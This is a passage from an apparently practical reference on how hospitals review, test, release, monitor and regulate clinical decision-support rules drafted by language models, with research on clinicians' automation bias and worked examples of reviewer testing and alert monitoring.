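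Reviewers tend to do nothing, so it matters what happens to a proposed rule when no one acts on it. If the rule is added unless someone objects, an inattentive reviewer lets in bad rules. Requiring approval usually does less harm, because inattention then keeps out good rules instead.

### Deferring to the model

Automation bias may arise partly because reviewers see the model's answer before forming their own. They then look for a reason to reject it, and approve it if they can't think of one.

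*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers. Half could consult GPT-4o's normal advice, and the other half could consult a version with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

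Physicians given normal advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Because the second group received flawed advice on only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Every physician had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

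An experiment with messages to patients more closely resembles reviewing a list of proposals. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with replies drafted by a model (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. If two such physicians checked each draft independently and either could stop it, about 44% of the faulty drafts would still get through.

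Trust built up by earlier correct answers may add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

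Clinicians don't always copy what a model writes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot from those of physicians whose patients had not. This is evidence against the idea that physicians there copied the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to wrong advice.

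A hospital can check for automation bias by mixing bad proposals into the review and labelling a random half of them as the model's. If reviewers reject fewer of the labelled ones, they are deferring to the model. An easy way to reduce this deference is to tell reviewers how often the model is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute) reports three experiments in a medical context, which found that warnings could reduce the influence of a biased AI, particularly when they stressed the risk of error. It is therefore probably better to tell reviewers "One in five of these proposals is wrong" than "80% of these proposals are right".

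### Persuasive reasons

A model's explanation can be true without supporting the rule. Suppose a model proposes counting everyone who takes metformin as diabetic, because metformin is a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes. That is true, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and to prevent diabetes. A reviewer who checks only the stated reason will approve a rule that is wrong about those patients.

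Citations can have the same effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

When a physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to recognise. Even so, checking that a source agrees with a proposal is not enough to establish that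 the proposal is right.

Evidence on longer explanations is mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time with the ranked list, 25% to 31% with the bare answer and 30% with the reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12 percentage points above those who worked alone.

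However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 cases each time, so the particular cases it got wrong could account for much of the difference. When the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. *From model failure to system harm* cites another randomised study, in which biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

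A team can test how much the rationale influences its reviewers by hiding it for a random half of the proposals. If reviewers approve many more proposals when they can see the rationale, someone should check whether the extra approvals are good. Until the team knows, showing the rationale only after the first vote is safer.

### What is missing from the list

Reviewers judge the items on a list, and nothing reminds them of an exception that the model left out. AI reviewers have similar trouble. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, concludes that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to identify.

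People notice gaps when they have something to compare the text with. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. These physicians could open the chart, but a clinician reviewing proposed rules usually has no complete set of rules to compare them with.

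A missing estimate can also influence a clinician's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or any combination of them. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each disease. For some clinicians, the software hid estimates that were likely to mislead and displayed a message leaving the decision to them. The table shows the results for the diseases with misleading estimates.

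| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the misleading estimates | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those estimates hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the estimates prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. The software used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which estimates to hide, so a real filter would make more mistakes. Clinicians reviewing rules might similarly assume that a filtered list contains every rule worth considering.

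If reviewers approve and reject proposed rules but never add any, they are probably looking only at the proposed rules. It helps to give them a short checklist of likely gaps, such as children, pregnancy, kidney disease and other ways of giving the same drug.

### Long lists and tired reviewers

Clinicians are likely to check less carefully as they work through a long list, but there is little direct evidence on how many proposals they can judge well in one sitting. The closest evidence is about time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI estimates at least two weeks later. They had limited time for half of the images.

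In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts gave more weight to the AI's advice. Tired reviewers may behave differently from hurried ones, though both have less attention to give.

Showing proposals in random order makes fatigue easier to detect, because bad proposals are then as likely to come early as late. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of the first 50 proposals and 96% of the last 50, while the time spent on each falls from 60 seconds to 10. Practice might explain some of the speed, but probably not the extra approvals. Giving two reviewers different random orders also makes it less likely that both are tired when they reach the same bad proposal.

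The amount of editing is a weaker sign. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 15% of 960 AI-drafted notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 2% of the words, and another changed 69%. An unchanged note may have been correct, and some of the variation reflects specialty and writing style. But if a reviewer never amends a proposal, their approvals are worth checking.

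### Errors that reading does not reveal

Reviewers and language models learn from many of the same textbooks and guidelines. If a guideline has changed since they learned it, the old advice may look right to both. The model can also repeat the clinicians' own errors, because the prompt normally contains the hospital's existing rules. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians can steer a model towards harmful suggestions as well as good ones.

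A second reviewer with the same background may share these errors, so it helps to have reviewers who make different mistakes. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 of the 100 errors, but all the systems together found 93. For clinical rules, a laboratory scientist or a specialist in diagnosis coding may know something that physicians and pharmacists don't. If everyone approves a rule and it then does badly on patient records, the team should look for a mistaken assumption common to the reviewers and the model.

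A reviewer can also agree with a rule's wording but be wrong about which patients it matches. The experts in the missing-data study wrote "diabetes" without realising that it would also match diabetes insipidus. One test is to ask reviewers to guess how many patients a rule will match before showing them the number. If a reviewer guesses 100 and the answer is 2,000, they have misunderstood either the rule or how the hospital records the condition, and should read some of the matching records before voting. The guess takes only a few seconds, but someone has to run the rule on the hospital's data first.

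### Reviewers who cannot refuse

An approval means little if the reviewer had no real opportunity to reject the rule. This can happen when programmers have already built the rule, the release date is fixed, and the project leader asks a junior doctor to sign the form between clinics. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that, besides being present, clinicians need enough knowledge, room to think, authority over the decision and an effective way to intervene.

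Clinicians' professional status may affect how much misleading estimates sway them. Jabbour and colleagues found that such estimates lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians. They suggest that people who usually work under supervision may have less confidence in their own judgement. However, they did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the groups also differ in training.

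The time a review needs can easily be calculated in advance. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on each of 500 proposals, the review takes about 33 hours of clinicians' time. If a hospital sets aside only an afternoon, most of the proposals will get no real scrutiny. It is also a warning sign if no reviewer has ever delayed a release, or if most approvals arrive in the last hour before a deadline.

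The hospital should schedule paid time for the review and let reviewers stop a rule without the project leader's consent. If the project team disagrees, it can appeal to a senior clinician outside the project. Counting "unsure" as a rejection also helps, because a junior doctor may find it easier to admit doubt than to contradict a consultant. These arrangements cost money and delay some good rules.

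### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A hospital can measure how many bad proposals its reviewers catch by planting faulty proposals among the model's. In an invented example, a pharmacist who is not a reviewer writes 20 proposals with known faults and mixes them into the model's list. The reviewers reject 14 of the 20, or 70%. They also reject 30 bad proposals that came from the model.

If the reviewers caught 70% of the real bad proposals too, there must have been 30/0.70, or about 43. They therefore approved about 13.

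| | Planted errors | Real bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 30 |
| Approved | 6 | About 13 (estimated) |
| Total | 20 | About 43 (estimated) |

If reviewers catch *c* of *n* planted errors and reject *R* real bad proposals, they have approved about *R*(*n* − *c*)/*c* bad ones. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 46% to 88%, so reviewers could have approved from about 4 to 36 bad proposals. With 60 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to 7 to 23.

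The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If reviewers caught only half of the real errors, there were 60 bad proposals and 30 got through. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

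The best planted errors are therefore real ones, such as rules that the hospital once approved and later had to withdraw. The pharmacist can also make small changes to good rules, such as replacing "60 and over" with "over 60", choosing a neighbouring code or deleting an exception. Reporting the catch rate for each type of error shows where reviewers need help. For example, they may catch nine out of ten wrong drugs but only a third of the missing exceptions.

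The test also needs some proposals known to be good, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 20 errors. Someone has to check that the 30 rejected proposals were bad. If ten of them were good, the estimated number of bad proposals approved falls from 13 to about nine.

The team should tell reviewers that some proposals are false ones planted as a test, but not which ones or how many. This is fairer than testing them secretly and may keep them alert, but they may then catch a higher share of errors than they would in reviews without planted proposals. The software must also block every planted proposal from release, even if reviewers approve it.

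### What the other remedies cost

If two clinicians each review the same 200 proposals at one minute per proposal, the review takes 6 hours 40 minutes of their combined time. The table uses invented figures to show roughly how much time each remedy might add.

| Remedy | Extra time for the two clinicians | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20 planted errors | 40 minutes | Someone has to write and remove them |
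| Write their own list first, for 30 minutes each | 1 hour | They may favour their own ideas |
| Give a reason for each of 150 approvals, at 30 seconds each | 2 hours 30 minutes | The reasons may become formulaic |
| Work in eight batches of 25, with five minutes to restart | 1 hour 10 minutes | The review takes days |
| Vote before seeing the rationale, then spend 20 seconds reconsidering | 2 hours 15 minutes | They may reject good but unfamiliar proposals |

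All five together would more than double the length of the review, so most hospitals will have to choose.

Besides revealing omissions, writing a list first makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that measures of this kind, known as cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered alone first, yet they abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the model disagreed.

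A reviewer's first vote, made before seeing the model's rationale, is worth keeping even if the reviewer later changes it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient before a model commented on it. On-site physicians who also examined the patients then compared the plans without knowing which ones had been informed by the model's comments. A hospital could likewise compare reviewers' first and final votes to see whether the model's rationale improves or worsens their decisions.

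*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a faulty AI after considering why its suggestion might be wrong. When clinicians must give written reasons, asking "For which patients would this rule be wrong?" is therefore likely to work better than asking why they approve the rule. The same paper reports that stricter measures improve decisions but that people find them harder to use. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found that forcing measures make automation bias worse. It is probably best to require written answers only for rules that affect treatment or silence an alert.

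Shorter batches have the least direct evidence but little potential for harm. A hospital can start with batches of 25 proposals and check whether clinicians miss planted errors more often near the end than near the beginning, though it will need several batches to tell.

### What reviewers catch

Clinicians still stop many errors, although the studies measure this in different ways. *For the record* cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught about a third of the faulty messages. The Kenyan clinical officers did not act on 42% of the harmful advice, and the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues resisted 65% of the model's wrong answers when their own first answers had been right.

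Reviewers have caught some errors in proposed rules as well. In the missing-data study, clinicians removed pulmonary hypertension from the model's codes, and the reviewers of Vanderbilt's alerts marked down a suggestion that included a drug that doesn't exist. Neither study measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

Even an imperfect review can prevent much harm. In the invented example with planted errors, review reduced the number of bad rules the hospital added from about 43 to about 13.

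## Releasing the rules and watching them afterwards

A rule that has passed its tests on past records still has to work on new patients. The amount of evidence it needs before release depends on how the hospital will use its output. A hospital can use the same list of diabetes codes to supply a variable for a research paper, remind a doctor about an overdue blood test, interrupt a prescription or place an order.

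### Matching the evidence to the use

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for how much decision-support software does by itself:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action, which a clinician must authorise for that patient |
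| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without a clinician authorising each case |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts what it does |

A rule can move up this scale without anyone changing its condition. An alert that recommends a potassium test is at A1. If the hospital adds a button with a ready-made order for the test, the rule moves to A2, and if the software places the order, it moves to A3. Clinicians' approval of the rule doesn't keep it at A2, because they approved a general condition months earlier and never saw the patient. Fixed rules should never reach A4, since they don't adapt.

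The scale doesn't distinguish a reminder in the corner of the screen from an alert that interrupts a doctor's work, because both only recommend. They still need different evidence, because false interruptions cause alert fatigue. The minimums in the table below are this reference's proposal. No regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tested them.

| Use | Level | Least evidence before full use | Reason |
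|---|---|---|---|
| Research variable | A0 at most | One clinician's approval, tests of the code, and charts of 50 newly matched patients | A mistake distorts a result, which researchers can correct |
| Background reminder | A1 | The above, plus a second clinician's approval, a replay on past records, 50 more charts and two weeks of silent running | Doctors can ignore a wrong reminder, but may come to rely on it and overlook the patients it misses |
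| Interruptive alert | A1 | The above, plus charts of patients the rule did not flag and a trial on one ward | Each false alert makes doctors less likely to read the next one |
| Rule that prepares or triggers an order | A2 or A3 | The above, plus 300 live matches in a row with no serious error and a comparison of care with and without the rule | A busy doctor may sign a ready-made order unread, and an automatic order may reach the patient before any doctor sees it |

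After 300 matches without an error, the upper limit on a rule's error rate is about 1%, as it was for sampled approvals. A rule that matches 20 patients a day reaches 300 matches in 15 days, but one that matches two patients a week would need nearly three years. The hospital should probably leave the slower rule as a recommendation or have a pharmacist confirm every order.

An extension to a rule needs the same kind of evidence as the rule itself. An exception that suppresses an interruptive alert therefore belongs in the third row of the table, however small the change looks. Reviewers need to read the charts of patients who would no longer trigger the alert.

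Hospitals can easily overlook a change of use. A team might approve a code list for a study, and a colleague might later reuse it in an alert because clinicians have already reviewed it. The approved list in the missing-data study could move from research to patient care if doctors start to act on the health score.

### Silent running

In silent running, the rule runs on live data and the software records its output without showing it to anyone treating patients. This catches faults that a replay can miss, because old records already include laboratory results that arrived late and corrections that staff made afterwards. In the stroke alert that Basit and colleagues built, silent running exposed the missing "as needed" medicines after every test had passed.

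The team should first compare the number of matches with the number predicted from the replay. Suppose a rule matched 40 patients a week in the replay. If patients arrive independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3, so nearly all weekly counts should fall between 28 and 52. If the rule matches only 15 a week during silent running, it probably depends on data that isn't yet in the record when it runs.

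The software should also log when each rule ran and when the clinician made the decision it was supposed to influence. A warning that two drugs interact comes too late to prevent the combination if the nurse has already given both.

Silent running also helps the team forecast the workload. Forty alerts a week is very few for a hospital with 200 doctors. But if 30 would go to the three doctors on one ward, an average of ten each, the team should ask those doctors whether they want the alert before turning it on.

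Someone reading the silent output may find a patient in immediate danger. The team needs to agree beforehand that whoever finds one will phone the treating doctor. It also needs to log each call, because the calls change the care the team is trying to observe.

No amount of silent running can reveal how clinicians will respond, since they don't see anything to respond to.

### From one site to full use

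The next step is to show the output to clinicians on one ward. An ordinary ward is better than the one where the rule's authors work, because the authors know what the alert means and will tolerate its faults. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of governance in that field, recommends gradual release with trained users, clear rules for overriding the software and a plan for withdrawing it, all of which apply equally to a simple alert.

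A hospital that is extending a rule to more wards can test whether it helps by introducing it in random order and comparing the wards that have it with those still waiting. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose 12 wards are due to receive a reminder to test thyroid function, and three wards, chosen at random, start each month. For the first three months, the waiting wards provide a comparison. If 60% of eligible patients get the test on wards with the reminder and 58% on wards without it, the reminder is having little effect, even if every match is correct. The trial takes little more work than an ordinary release, but it may not give a clear answer if the rule matches few patients.

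Before full use, the hospital needs a way to switch the rule off. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design this switch before an AI tool goes live. For a clinical rule, the switch should restore the previous version. In the invented home-monitoring example, the team replaced a rule that required nurses to phone every patient with oxygen saturation below 92%. If the switch only deleted the replacement, low oxygen would no longer trigger a call for anyone.

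A person on duty at night should be able to switch the rule off without committee approval. The switch is worth testing on a quiet day, including whether the software also cancels any orders that the rule prepared but no doctor signed. When the rule is switched off, the hospital has to tell clinicians, because some of them will have stopped checking for themselves.

After turning off a faulty rule, the hospital still has to find the patients it affected. To do that, it needs a log of every match, with the patient, the time and the version of the rule. The British practices affected by the QRISK2 error had to go back over patients' records. The same job would be far harder for a hospital that couldn't tell which version was running on which day.

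### Rules that broke unnoticed

Clinical rules failed silently in hospitals long before language models could suggest any. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, so an alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. In 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone, and nobody updated the alert.

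Patients whose records contained the drug's old code still triggered the alert, so alerts fell gradually as doctors started new patients on the drug under the new code. The fault lasted until 2013, when one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert and it failed to appear. The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, and 27 of the 29 who answered had seen at least one such malfunction.

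In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 cases from 14 organisations. The most common causes were mistakes in building the rule, mistakes in its design, and new codes or terms that the rule didn't recognise. Hospitals most often learned of a malfunction when a user complained, but users seldom report an alert that has stopped appearing.

Language models make it easy to produce rules with long code lists, and failures in these rules may be even harder to notice. A rule that depends on one drug code eventually stops working if that code changes, but if one of 400 codes stops matching, the rule's total number of matches may barely change. The software should therefore count matches for each code as well as for the whole rule.

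### What to watch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system after release. Some of the hospitals may have had one without reporting it. The studies also covered AI systems generally, and a fixed rule has fewer ways to go wrong, but the amiodarone case shows that fixed rules need monitoring too.

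Little research exists on how to monitor these rules after release. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found limited direct evidence on monitoring in live use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for studies to establish which measurements should trigger action. Until those studies exist, each hospital has to choose its own thresholds. The thresholds below are invented starting points.

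| Signal | Investigate when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (how often the rule matches) | The monthly count is 30% above or below the count at release, or a code that usually matches stops matching | The right number of matches for the wrong patients |
| Override rate (the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss) | It moves by 10 percentage points, or one ward differs sharply from the rest | Wrong recommendations that clinicians accept |
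| Sampled correctness | Five or more of the month's 20 charts show a wrong match | Rare errors, and patients the rule failed to flag |
| Harm reports | Anyone reports serious harm or a near miss | Harm that nobody connects with the rule |

A rule's firing rate is the quickest measure to obtain. *Validation is not enough* lists signals that hospitals can track before they know how patients fared, including missing data, data delays, firing rates and the time clinicians take to act. For a sepsis alert, staff may need days or weeks to establish which patients had sepsis.

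The baseline for a rule's firing rate should stay fixed so that a slow decline can be detected. If a rule starts at 100 matches a week and its matches fall by 2% each week, it will be down to 35 after a year. Comparing each week with the week before would show only a 2% drop each time, whereas comparing each week with the original 100 would show a 30% drop after about 18 weeks. A fixed baseline produces false alarms for seasonal conditions such as influenza, where the same month of the previous year is a fairer comparison.

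Some hospitals could also keep an artificial patient in a copy of the live system and check every morning that the rule still matches. This test works only if the software enters the drug afresh each time, from the same menu that doctors use. An artificial patient created before the amiodarone code changed would have kept triggering the alert for years, because its record would have contained the old code.

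The override rate is harder to interpret. Suppose doctors dismiss 450 of an alert's 500 warnings in a month. If a pharmacist reviews 50 of the dismissed warnings and finds that the doctors were right to dismiss 40, the rule needs narrowing. If they were right to dismiss only ten, the rule is sound but doctors have stopped reading its warnings. For a rule that prepares orders, a very low override rate may also be a problem, because it may mean that doctors sign the orders without checking them.

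Reviewing a sample of charts each month can show whether a rule is still correct, which the rates alone cannot show. These samples can be much smaller than the ones used before release because they accumulate. If a rule is normally correct for 90% of the patients it flags, a random sample of 20 flagged patients will contain five or more errors by chance in about 4% of months. If the rule deteriorates until it is correct for only 70%, the sample will reach that threshold in about 76% of months, so two or three checks will probably reveal the fault. Each sample should also include a few charts of unflagged patients.

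The hospital can make harm easier to report by putting a reporting link in the alert itself. Clinicians also need a link elsewhere in the record to report alerts that they expected but didn't get.

### When to review a rule again

A rule can start giving wrong results even if its code hasn't changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, attributes this problem in AI models to changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and data from other systems. A fixed rule depends on most of the same things.

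Some of the changes come on known dates. Each September, a US hospital can compare the coming year's new and deleted diagnosis codes with every approved list. New drugs and guidelines arrive less predictably. If the record for each rule names the guideline it came from, a librarian or pharmacist can find every affected rule when the guideline changes, without relying on anyone's memory.

Other changes come from inside the hospital. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes a reassessment, in proportion to the change, whenever there are new versions, altered data feeds, new devices, shifts in the patient population or redesigned workflows. If the laboratory replaces its creatinine test, for instance, the team can rerun the kidney rules on the first few weeks of new results without asking clinicians again whether creatinine is relevant.

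When the team runs the language model again, the new proposals have to go through approval and testing like the old ones, even if the prompt hasn't changed. In the missing-data study, the second run produced an approved list that filled 62% more values than the first. To save time, reviewers can concentrate on the differences between the lists, as long as the team also tests the combined list. The team should also look at what the new run left out. If the model no longer proposes a code that clinicians approved last year, that is no reason to delete the code, though it may be worth asking why.

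*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every update as a formal change, with version control, criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. For a hospital with hundreds of rules, this could mean a lot of paperwork. One compromise is to give every rule an expiry date, perhaps one year for rules that prepare orders and three for research lists. If nobody is willing to renew a rule, it may no longer be needed. But because an alert that expires unnoticed does the same damage as one that breaks, the software should warn the rule's owner well before the expiry date.

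### Who answers for an approved rule

A rule suggested by a model involves the company that trained the model, the hospital staff who wrote the prompt, the clinicians who approved the proposal, the programmer who coded it and the doctor who acted on the result. If the rule harms a patient, each can blame someone else. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls this kind of gap in clinical AI an "accountability vacuum", and distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports that a 2026 brief from the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties.

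A hospital that writes and runs its own rule should bear most of the responsibility for it, since there is no vendor to share the work. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* would leave local authorisation and oversight with the institution even when a vendor supplies the system, and it calls for a named clinical owner. The owner should have the authority to withdraw the rule and the time to read the monthly figures. When the owner changes jobs, the hospital has to name a replacement, or the figures will go unread.

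The reviewing clinicians are responsible only for how carefully they answered the questions they were asked. A physician who confirmed that a drug suppresses the immune system did not vouch for the code, the data feed or the alert's wording. The approval record should therefore include the questions as well as the answers. It should list as approvers only people who had the power to refuse approval.

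The treating doctor remains responsible for the decision, but can weigh a recommendation properly only if they can see what it is based on. How a court would divide the blame is uncertain and will differ between countries.

### United States law

In the United States, software with a medical purpose may be a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration. Congress has excluded some decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is FDA's final version, though it is not legally binding. To fall outside device regulation, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

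1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

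Many ordinary hospital rules can meet these conditions. FDA's examples include order sets that clinicians choose from, drug allergy warnings, reminders to order HbA1c tests for people with diabetes, and a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

The fourth condition concerns the clinician who receives the recommendation, so earlier approval by two specialists doesn't satisfy it. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the data required, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the logic. The output should also mention any relevant facts missing for the patient. For a simple rule, most of this fits behind a link in the alert, which could open a note such as "Potassium was 3.1 on Tuesday, and you have ordered digoxin", followed by the guideline and the rule's test results. Explicit rules are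 much easier to explain this way than a neural network's output.

FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. The invented home-monitoring rule, which directs a nurse to phone a patient at once, might therefore count as a device. A rule that places orders by itself might also count, because no one exercises judgement before the order is placed. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

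These conditions depend on what the software is for, and they apply in the same way whether a hospital's own staff wrote the rule or a model suggested it. A separate regulation (21 CFR 807.65) exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make solely for their own practice. A large hospital would need legal advice on whether it can rely on that exemption.

The government also certifies software for health records, and in 2026 it loosened the requirements. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers who supplied predictive tools as part of certified software previously had to disclose details about them in a "model card". The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. Yesil's *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (2026) reports that the final rule removed 14, along with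 the model cards. ONC, the office that runs the programme, presents the change as a reduction in developers' costs in its official summary, *HTI-5 Final Rule*.

Both the old and the new requirements apply to developers of certified software, so a hospital isn't subject to them merely because it writes its own rules. Hospitals may still be affected indirectly, by knowing less about the predictive tools they buy. Yesil notes that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, has promised to keep publishing the information voluntarily, but smaller companies don't have to. A hospital that plans to use a vendor's risk score in its own rule should ask for the documentation before signing the contract.

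### European and English rules

EU law can apply directly to a hospital's own rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating individual patients. An alert that recommends a drug for a particular patient will usually qualify, while a code list used only to count patients for research usually won't.

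Article 5(5) of the regulation exempts hospitals from much of the normal approval process for devices they make and use themselves. In return, the hospital must meet the general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, document the device, publish a declaration and review experience from the device's use. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well. The exemption ends if the hospital transfers the device to another legal entity, so giving an alert to a neighbouring hospital could make the full requirements apply.

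The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) is harder to apply. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and recital 12 excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. The language model is an AI system under that definition. The approved rule infers nothing when it runs, but it was not defined solely by people. The finished software probably falls outside the Act, although the text doesn't address rules that a model drafted and clinicians approved.

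The answer would be different if the hospital used a model to advise on patients directly. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that the Act places duties on both the providers who put AI systems on the market and the deployers who use them. For AI in medical devices, the duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start no earlier than August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

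Two clinical safety standards for health software are mandatory in the NHS in England. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make the software and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy it. A hospital that writes its own decision-support rules and uses them on patients does both, so it should expect to meet both standards, whether or not a language model suggested the rules.

Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The organisation keeps a hazard log of what could go wrong and how it has reduced each risk, and argues in a report, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a new exception to an arrhythmia alert, it might record the hazard as "alert fails to appear for a patient with a true arrhythmia", the cause as lidocaine given for two reasons at once, and the control as a monthly sample of silenced alerts.

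*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a more practical checklist, which staff at one NHS trust based largely on problems they met while introducing AI to detect fractures. These included gaps in safety, staffing, procurement and monitoring. Other projects in the trust have since used the checklist, but its developers don't count this as independent validation. A hospital could take the same approach to its rules by building a checklist from the malfunctions in its own records.
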